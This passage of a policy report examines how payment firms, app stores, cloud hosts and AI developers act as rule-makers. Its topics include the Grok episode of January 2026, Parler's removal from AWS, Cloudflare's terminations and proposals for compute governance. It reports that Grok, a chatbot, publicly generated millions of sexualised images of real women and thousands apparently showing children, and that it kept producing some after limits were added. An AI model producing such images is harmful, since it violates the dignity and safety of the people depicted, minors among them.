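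In footnotes that went further than the text, the attorneys general cited Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub as a precedent and listed an article about Civitai losing its card processor among the actions they were "glad to see". Both cut-offs affected lawful work as well as abusive material. A compliance officer who checked the references could reasonably conclude that the officials approved of broad cut-offs as well as targeted ones.

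Few answers have become public. Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it learned of them. This amounts to responding to complaints, which the attorneys general had said was not enough. The other five firms did not immediately comment. Nine months later, UltraViolet and its allies wrote that payment processors and search companies had not heeded the request. This may be too harsh on Mastercard, which by June 2026 had added unauthorised synthetic depictions of real people to its examples of forbidden products. Whether the letter prompted that change is unknown.

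### Grok undresses people in public

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a Musk company that also owned X and is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. Grok has an account on X, where users can publicly send it requests. At the end of December 2025, X added a feature that let people edit any posted photo with Grok in one click. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, and it posted the results in public replies, often beneath the victim's own post.

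Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

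The better-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), is higher, at about 3 million sexualised images produced by Grok in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The centre, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that time. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and realistic. To count those showing children, staff used AI to find candidates, then checked by hand and identified 101 in which the person was clearly under 18.

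The rest is multiplication:

- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505% of the sample
- 0.505% of 4.62 million images ≈ 23,300

The published figure of 23,338 implies an unrounded total of about 4.62 million, so each picture in the sample represents about 231 others on X.

Because the sample contained only 101 cases, the estimate is sensitive to chance. The usual 95% margin is about twice the square root of the count, or 20 images either way, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The figure of 3 million rests on nearly 13,000 images, so its margin is only about 1%.

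The larger doubts are about what the researchers counted. Their definition of "sexualised" included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so many of the 3 million pictures would be legal if the subject had agreed to them. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs, and could not tell whether the people shown had consented or whether a picture had been sexual to begin with. Other choices would make the number for children too low. Hand checking removes false alarms but cannot recover pictures that the software missed, and the researchers did not count teenagers whose age was unclear. The total also excludes anything people made privately in the Grok app or on its website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material (CSAM), said people had used the app to make sexual images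 of children aged 11 to 13.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, points to a lower figure. It covered more than 20,000 images from the early part of the episode. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or under, and AI Forensics staff reviewed that group and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is at most 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's rate, and would scale to about 7,000 images. The two groups used different definitions and dates, so neither figure refutes the other. The evidence supports an estimate of many thousands, but not a more precise number.

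### Limits, blocks and letters

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but free users could still edit pictures by other means, according to Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* reports that Molla, who was not a paying subscriber, could still get Grok to make a woman in a generated picture look younger. Eight days later Conger and colleagues reported that Grok mostly refused requests for bikinis on X but would still dress women in leotards, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

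Lawfare contrasted Musk's response with Google's after Gemini produced embarrassing pictures of Black and Asian Nazis. Google turned off image generation until it had fixed the problem, whereas Musk started charging for Grok's.

Governments moved faster than companies. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Malaysia lifted its block first, after saying that safeguards were in place, according to Particle News. Regulators in several countries, including Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January that Grok had kept operating in the United States with little government intervention. California had opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI later that month.

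On 9 January a group of Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the safeguards improved. One of their complaints was that X knew about the images and had responded negligently at best, which would have been grounds for removing a smaller app. Twenty-eight women's groups and other nonprofits made a similar request in an open letter. Both apps stayed in the stores. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that Apple and Google did not reply to repeated questions, and noted that the companies' own policies forbid such apps and that they had removed similar ones from other developers.

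### What the payment firms did

In The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*, Elizabeth Lopatto contrasted payment companies' handling of Grok with their years of aggressive action against child abuse material. No card network, bank or processor is publicly known to have suspended X or xAI, fined an acquirer over them or explained its decision.

Mastercard's rules govern transactions, and while image editing on X was free, a request for a fake involved no payment. X's response made the question more pressing, because once it restricted the feature to subscribers, anyone with legitimate access to it there had paid. Subscribers can also pay through X's iOS or Android app, in which case the app store collects the money and the customer's bank sees a purchase from Apple or Google. The card networks therefore could not have cut off every subscription without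 involving the app stores.

Payment firms may have acted in private. Mastercard never contacted Valve directly about Steam's games, and outsiders learned of its role only because Valve described it. A bank could have asked X about Grok in early January, which might partly explain the limits X imposed. There is no evidence that this happened, but even if it did, there would probably be none unless X complained.

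### Lawsuits and investigations since January

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed the first prominent suit on 15 January over deepfakes that Grok had made of her. According to Futurism (2026), xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. In July, xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that xAI accused him of misusing Grok to make child abuse material. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued Musk's companies. One of them says abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

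On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and other Musk companies under their consumer protection laws. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. According to *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (OPB, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. The company replied that users had worked aggressively to get around its protections and that it had tightened them promptly. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that xAI sends tips about AI-generated abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, but that more than 90% of the tips lack the information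 needed to act on them.

The states are suing over how the companies designed and advertised their own product, which avoids much of the usual argument about Section 230. The underlying law remains unsettled. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2026) that no platform had mass-produced such pictures itself before. She thought the laws on child abuse material posed the biggest risk to the company.

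Later checks suggest that the January limits were incomplete. In June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok, while a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used old pictures of her abuse to make new ones (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, 2026).

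InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors in May it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some over Grok. That total is an upper limit on what the company expected to pay for the Grok claims. Even a tenth of it would far exceed any penalty in Mastercard's rulebook for a single offending merchant.

### Do chokepoints spare the powerful?

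Critics have concluded from Grok that payment firms and app stores are strict with small companies and lenient with large ones. The contrast with Civitai supports them. Civitai lost card payments over sexual content that was mostly lawful, while X kept them after its own chatbot published millions of sexualised pictures of real women. Apple and Google removed 58 apps after one report by researchers, yet left Grok in place despite letters from senators and 28 campaign groups.

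Other cases fit the theory badly. Pornhub was one of the most visited sites in the world when the card networks withdrew. Most nudify sites are small, and Amazon, Cloudflare and Google kept serving most of those Indicator examined. Even in the app stores, 44 of the listings the Tech Transparency Project identified survived the first round of removals. A small seller has no protection once a supplier decides to act, but it may go unnoticed for years.

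There are several innocent explanations for X's treatment. One is that most of what happens on X and in Grok has nothing to do with fake nudes, so removing the apps would have cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. This is a good reason not to ban X outright, but it doesn't explain why nobody took a smaller step. American Express had blocked only Backpage's adult section, and Visa kept serving Pornhub's sister sites that used professional actors. An app store could have left X alone and removed only the separate Grok app, which kept producing sexual images after X had limited them.

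A second explanation is that no court had found the pictures illegal, and many may not have been. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, lawyers usually read "intimate" in the Take It Down Act to mean nude, which would exclude most of the bikini pictures. But no court had ruled against Pornhub or Civitai either when their payments stopped, and Mastercard's rule lets it refuse lawful sales that harm its brand. If payment firms had applied the same standard to X, the legal uncertainty would not have stopped them from cutting it off. The pictures of children should have worried them most, because federal law treats some sexual images of minors as criminal even without full nudity.

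The seller's size explains more, because Mastercard's penalty does not grow with it. If X's acquirer handled $500 million a year in payments and kept 1%, it would earn $5 million a year, 25 times the full penalty. Unlike Civitai's acquirer, it would have good reason to investigate and negotiate first. The bank would do this for profit even if no one there favoured Musk.

Fear may also have played a part. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, and a court had dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending. Trump's 2025 order on debanking had directed regulators to look for banks that dropped customers for political reasons. A bank that cut off X could expect a lawsuit, a political row and perhaps a federal inquiry, while cutting off Civitai carried none of these risks. There is no direct evidence that any firm reasoned this way.

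The evidence best supports a narrower claim than the critics make. Suppliers act when a customer is visible, easy to replace and mainly associated with sex, and they hesitate when refusing would be expensive for them. A customer's power matters because it makes refusal more expensive. Adult performers have noticed a similar inconsistency. When 404 Media reported that Stripe was taking payments for AI platforms that exploited performers' images while refusing sex workers as customers, one critic called it "a slap in the face".

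### Laws that put duties on suppliers

Three laws offer alternatives to leaving these decisions to the firms. They differ mainly in who has a duty and who decides that a site is unlawful.

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites that carry users' material to remove such an image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. It places no duty on card networks, cloud companies or app stores. The Act helps a woman whose photograph Grok has publicly edited only if the picture counts as intimate. The definition extends beyond nudity to images of sexual fluids on an identifiable person's body, so it would cover some of the worst pictures from January but few of the ordinary bikini ones. The Act offers little against a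 nudify service that sends a fake privately to its customer, because there may be nothing online to take down until the customer posts it.

California's AB 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, lets victims sue companies that knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making or distribution of sexual deepfakes, and recover up to $250,000. A court will presume that a company is responsible if, more than 30 days after receiving evidence about a deepfake pornography service, it still supplies something the service needs to operate. A processor or host that has ignored a nudify site therefore has a strong reason to act once it receives such evidence. San Francisco's city attorney first sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The city attorney can now send evidence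 to the sites' suppliers as well as pursue operators, who may be abroad.

The California law also shares FOSTA's weakness, which is that a host earning $20 a month from a site will drop it rather than pay a lawyer to check an accusation. The damage should be smaller than it was under FOSTA because the law covers only services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes, and few lawful businesses resemble them. But the same limit excludes Grok, which people mostly use for other things. A legislature could hardly avoid this if it wanted to protect general-purpose services from careless accusations, but it leaves suppliers with a legal reason to drop a small nudify site and none to question a large chatbot.

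Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom needs a court order to force companies to stop supporting a site. It can apply for one if the site breaks its duties under the act and does not put things right. The order can cover payment and advertising firms, and in more serious cases the court can order internet providers or app stores to block access. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the United Kingdom and proportionate to the risk. In urgent cases it can make a temporary order before Ofcom has finished investigating.

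A payment firm that receives such an order does not have to judge the site or defend its decision to a senator, and the site can argue its case in court. The act also applies to mixed services, so a court could in principle order payment firms to stop serving X. But the process is slow because Ofcom has to build a case first, and the orders protect people in only one country. Ofcom's powers over nudify sites also depend on which duty the site has broken. In November 2025 it fined the company behind one such site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for making fake nudes of people without their consent.

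## Cloud, hosting and API providers as rule-makers

A British court has to weigh the harm before it orders suppliers to stop serving a site. Amazon took the social network Parler offline in January 2021 without a court order, giving about a day's notice, and a US judge declined Parler's request to make Amazon restore its service.

### Amazon and Parler

Parler described itself as a conservative competitor to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It claimed 15 million accounts and ran on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). At the time, AWS's acceptable use policy banned content that was "obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable". AWS said it had complained to Parler repeatedly about posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS wrote that Parler had no effective way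 of enforcing the policy and that it would suspend the site at the end of the next day. Apple and Google dropped Parler's app at about the same time.

Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an injunction forcing AWS to host it until the case ended. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused, giving her reasons in *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler first alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. But Parler produced no evidence of an agreement, and AWS could not have treated similar posts on Twitter's main feed more leniently because it did not yet host that feed.

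AWS's contract let it terminate a customer immediately whenever it had the right to suspend them, and it could suspend any customer in breach. This weakened Parler's contract claim, which had seemed more plausible because the preceding clause gave customers 30 days to fix a breach and AWS had given Parler far less. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke the policy, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. A third claim, that AWS had wrongly interfered with Parler's business, failed because AWS had apparently only used its rights under the contract.

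Parler said it faced extinction, but it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the damage, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein also found that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent posts two weeks after the riot. Parler did not invoke the First Amendment, because the amendment restrains governments, not Amazon.

The contract ruling matters for any site that carries users' posts. A large site will nearly always contain something "otherwise objectionable", so under such terms its host can drop the site at any time, and the customer gets the 30 days only if the host allows them. In July 2021 AWS adopted a shorter policy that bans illegal activity, incitement to violence and child abuse material but no longer mentions objectionable content.

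Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reports that when Rothstein ruled, Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller American host, about five weeks after AWS stopped hosting it. A small site can easily replace its host, but a network with millions of accounts needs one that can handle the traffic and will accept the controversy.

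### Cloudflare's three terminations

Cloudflare sells a network protection service that sits between a website and its visitors and absorbs attacks that flood the site with traffic. In August 2017 the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, published an article slandering Heather Heyer, who had been killed while opposing a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The domain-name company GoDaddy dropped the site, and Cloudflare followed within days.

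In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company's terms let it drop anyone "at our sole discretion". Mastercard's rule on brand-damaging sales uses nearly the same phrase. The tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. In an email to staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), Prince said more bluntly that he had "had enough".

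Prince then argued publicly against his own decision. ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer* reports his warning that without a clear framework, a few companies would largely determine what could be online. LINX's *Cloudflare critiques own decision not to serve Daily Stormer* notes that the first people to ask Cloudflare to drop the site were hackers who wanted to attack it without Cloudflare in the way.

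Two years later a gunman murdered 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and police linked him to a manifesto posted on the message board 8chan. Cloudflare dropped 8chan within two days. According to *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, the University of Notre Dame's summary of Prince's explanation, he appealed to the rule of law, arguing that people should know the rules in advance and see them applied consistently, and that a private company has little authority to promise this. He made an exception for 8chan because its operators had refused to moderate even after earlier killers posted there.

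The third site was Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised to harass people, many of them transgender. On 31 August 2022, as a campaign against the forum grew, Cloudflare explained why it would keep protecting such sites. It said authoritarian governments had asked it to drop human rights groups far more often after the first two terminations, sometimes quoting Cloudflare's reasoning. But three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, saying that threats on the forum had escalated into an emergency faster than the police could respond.

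None of the three sites disappeared for good:

| Site | Cloudflare left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Stormer | August 2017 | Moved to the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach; later reappeared under a series of other domain names |
| 8chan | August 2019 | Returned in November 2019 as 8kun |
| Kiwi Farms | September 2022 | Back within days, with outages for several weeks |

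8chan stayed offline for three months because other firms also refused to serve it. It replaced Cloudflare almost at once, but the new provider's own supplier then cut it off. Kiwi Farms recovered faster, but researchers at the University of Cambridge found that its traffic and posts had both fallen by about half, so fewer people took part in the harassment.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military concerned how a customer used its cloud storage rather than what the customer published. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. On 15 August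 Microsoft (2025) announced that a law firm, Covington & Burling, would review the allegations, and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft did not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company had never opened the customer's files because it protects customers' privacy. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out.

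A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' files will usually depend on outsiders in this way, and this gives the customer warning. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's report that the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational ability. Microsoft disabled the services nearly six weeks after it announced its review. Mastercard's penalty discounts push a bank to act within two business days, which is too fast for a proper inquiry. Microsoft inquired first, and its customer had time to leave.

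Berger argues that governments and courts seldom restrain intelligence agencies in wartime, so a supplier may be the only effective check. He also doubts that suppliers are well placed to judge, and asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel. Governments may respond by avoiding foreign suppliers altogether, which would remove the check. His call for published rules on when a supplier will cut off a state seems sensible, since Microsoft published the ban but not what proof it would require.

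### Should firms deep in the infrastructure moderate less?

Many internet lawyers and engineers think that a company should police content less the further it stands from the people who post it. Their main reason is that a social network can delete one post, while a host or protection service can usually only drop the customer, which takes everything the customer's users have written offline. When AWS dropped Parler over 26,000 suspect posts, it cut off 15 million accounts. Users also have no contract with the host or protection service, so they get no notice or reasons and cannot appeal.

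The EFF also argued that domain registrars and security services should not judge what customers say, because they often have few competitors and little claim to be publishers (Fortune, 2017). "Any tactic used now to silence neo-Nazis will soon be used against others," it wrote. Cloudflare's account of the requests it later received from authoritarian governments supports this prediction, although Cloudflare is the only source for it and had a position to defend.

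The case against restraint starts with sites where nobody closer to the user will act. Parler preferred not to moderate, 8chan's operators refused to, and harassment was the main purpose of Kiwi Farms. The host and the protection service are then the only private firms left that can intervene, and a victim may be in danger before a court acts. Continued service is not neutral in its effects either, because a harassment site with enemies stays online only if somebody shields it from attack. Many people would also say a company should be free to decline such a customer, as a printer may.

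These objections work better against hosts than against protection services. A host stores the material on its own machines and can warn a customer and ask it to remove particular posts, as AWS says it did. A protection service mostly passes traffic along. Its withdrawal leaves the material in place but exposes the site to criminals, who then decide whether it stays up. So there is a good case for hosts to act after warnings, and for protection services to wait for a court order unless someone's life is in danger. Cloudflare's decision on Kiwi Farms fits that exception better than its decision on the Daily Stormer, which rested on Prince's anger.

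### How usage policies travel

The developer of an AI model writes a usage policy and uses contracts to impose it on every business that builds on its API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers, to customers who reach its Claude models through cloud companies or resellers, and to the end users of all their products. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic can therefore break its rules by typing a request into another company's app, and the app's owner may then lose access to Claude.

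OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, also require any service that gives outsiders direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval first. An ordinary app that uses a model for some of its features does not need approval.

Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI sell access to models from several developers, and customers must follow the marketplace's terms as well as the developer's. The copies of a developer's rules that other companies pass on to customers can also go out of date. For example, the documentation of Databricks, a data company, includes a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 7 November 2025, a year before the approval requirement took effect.

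Powerful customers can negotiate the rules. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with governments, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners, while small app developers have to accept the standard terms.

### Four developers on adult content

The four best-known American AI developers disagree about lawful sexual material involving adults. xAI now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the date of Anthropic's policy and quotes xAI's clause on real people.

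| Developer | Version | Treatment of adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and "erotic chats" |
| Google | December 2024 | Bans material made for pornography or sexual gratification; may make exceptions for art, education and science |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | No general ban; forbids sexual violence, nonconsensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material |
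| xAI | 14 August 2026 | Bans undressing real people or altering their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context; Grok has offered adult modes |

OpenAI's written rule on sexual content allows more than its products do. In February 2025 it relaxed the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so that "only sexual content involving minors" was prohibited outright, according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção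 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). A developer who reads only the usage policy could build a product that OpenAI permits but that depends on content its models won't generate.

xAI started from the permissive end. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* records that in July 2025 it released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode, and Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, found Grok companions designed for erotic roleplay. An earlier version of its policy forbade showing a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner", which arguably left out the bikini pictures of January 2026. The current wording is broad enough to cover most of them.

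According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's latest revision of its rules clarified that they do not exclude any industry as such. This is a better principle than the FDIC's old list of suspect industries because it is based on what customers do. For a publisher of erotica, though, the ban on sexual content has the same effect as a ban on the industry.

### One romance app and its suppliers

Suppose a company wants to sell an app that writes romance novels to order, with explicit scenes for adult readers. Claude could write the courtship but not the explicit scenes. OpenAI's policy allows them if the company keeps minors out, but the model may refuse to write them, or start refusing after an update. The company could instead run an open-weight model itself, but the developer's licence or other rules may still forbid explicit content. Stability AI, for example, banned sexually explicit uses of its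 image models in 2025.

Hosting is the easiest part of running a service that offers AI-written erotic fiction. AWS's current policy does not forbid lawful erotica, though a model rented through its marketplace is also subject to its developer's restrictions. App stores are stricter. Apple's review guidelines ban explicit descriptions of sexual activity meant to arouse, so the phone version would have to leave those scenes out, and readers could get them only on a website.

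The website then needs its own way to take card payments. Stripe's ban on pornography has covered literature as well as pictures, so the company would need a specialist processor. A 15% fee would be $1.50 a month per reader, no more than the lowest usual app-store commission. The company could afford this, but its acquirer may have to register it as a high-risk seller and decide how Mastercard's consent rules apply to a novel with no real people in it.

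The company can sell only what all its suppliers allow. It could probably sell explicit scenes only on a website, using a permissive model and a specialist payment processor. Violent or incestuous fiction would narrow its options further. No supplier has banned the book, but no supplier alone could tell the writers how to get it published.

### Hugging Face and its next owner

Companies that run their own models usually download them from a model host. Hugging Face, the largest, had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million developers by October 2026, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Its content policy allows adult material if uploaders mark it as not for all audiences, and forbids sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. That ban is hard to enforce, as the disguised copies of Civitai's models show, because a file's name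 need not reveal whom the model imitates and the images are made on other people's computers.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department had not formally challenged the deal by late October.

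Although the competition inquiry gives the government no say over content rules, it bears on them because a host's power to set rules depends on how easily its users can leave. A developer who disliked Nvidia's rules could post the files on another site, as Civitai's users did, but would lose most of the audience. Nvidia would also have more to lose than an independent Hugging Face if a model on the site caused a scandal, so it might remove more models to avoid one.

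### Refusing one request

A developer that runs its own model receives every request and can refuse one without dropping the customer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated classifiers, blocklists, human reviewers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Anthropic's safeguards can block a single output, and under its policy a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the customer or slow their access before suspending or terminating the account.

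Filtering individual requests is far less destructive than dropping a whole customer. Suppose the romance app sends 100,000 requests a day and a filter wrongly blocks one in 200. The app loses 500 requests a day, while a mistaken termination would stop all 100,000. But those errors add up to more than 180,000 a year, and hardly anyone will notice them. Parler's removal made headlines and went before a judge within days. A user is unlikely to sue over one missing scene, and critics cannot read or defend a scene the model never wrote.

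The precision also depends on reading what people type, which may be a private draft or a confession. Microsoft refused on principle to do this with stored files. Developers can't always do it either. Anthropic states in its terms for Bedrock and Vertex AI that, subject to an exception, its technology gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs there, so monitoring falls mainly to Amazon and Google. Claude keeps the refusals Anthropic trained into it, and may decline to write an explicit scene on Amazon's servers even though nobody at Anthropic can see the request.

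## Governing AI through computing providers

When a business uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the cloud company may be the only firm able to monitor how the business uses it. Since 2023 some researchers have proposed that governments require cloud companies to check their largest AI customers, report on them and cut off those that break the law. A cloud company would then act much like an acquirer, but a government would write the rules instead of Visa or Mastercard.

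### Why computing seemed easy to regulate

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argued that computing power is easier for a government to control than data or algorithms, the other two inputs needed to build an AI model, because it has four properties that help.

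Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Amazon announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published dataset or paper. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds, so a regulator can set a threshold and check it. The supply is also concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines TSMC needed to do it.

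They argued for controls on training because a finished model is much harder to track. A copy runs on relatively little hardware, and someone can steal it or post it online. A regulator that waits until people misuse a model may be unable to find the computers running it.

Most AI development takes place on rented chips, and outside China most of the data centres that can train large models belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its customers are doing, so a government that wants to know who is training what has to ask these companies.

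### What the cloud company would do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. The US government would set a threshold of computing high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and adjust it as the technology changed. It would tell cloud companies what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would also need staff who could design and enforce the scheme with the industry, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules.

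*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and others, proposes four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they would protect AI models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would record how much computing each customer used and give this information to the government when the law required it. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers were doing what they had declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

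Suppose a start-up asks to rent 10,000 chips for three months. The cloud company would check the start-up's identity and owners, record its usage and report that the job had passed the threshold. If the law required a safety audit, the cloud company would withhold the chips until it saw one. It would not need to read the start-up's code or data, the paper argues, because it already has most of the information needed to tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much computing it has used.

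Sastry and colleagues argued that the government should make the rules about who can use cloud services and that cloud companies should carry them out. They worried that a company deciding for itself would accept too many customers, because it earns money from each one. Card payments have the opposite problem, with acquirers dropping lawful sellers too readily.

### What became of the proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, adopted part of the plan. It required companies to tell the government about very large computing clusters and about training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used. It also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

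In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, however small, and so to far more customers than Egan and Heim's threshold. A customer who spends $20 a month might bring in $50 of profit a year, less than the $60 cost of an hour of a compliance officer's time. Cloud companies would therefore have had the same reason as the image site's acquirer to turn away doubtful small customers. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the department has apparently never finalised the cloud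 rule.

A second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in Biden's last week in office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that cloud providers were expected to ask whether a customer intended to export a model, and to apply for a licence if so. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

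Customer checks remain a condition of some chip sales. A January 2026 rule on selling some advanced chips to China requires the recipient to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The rule focuses on customers' countries, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to identify who was building dangerous models.

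### Two models disappear for 19 days

In 2026 the government went directly to the AI developers instead. Adam Conner (2026), who works at a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, traces how it came about.

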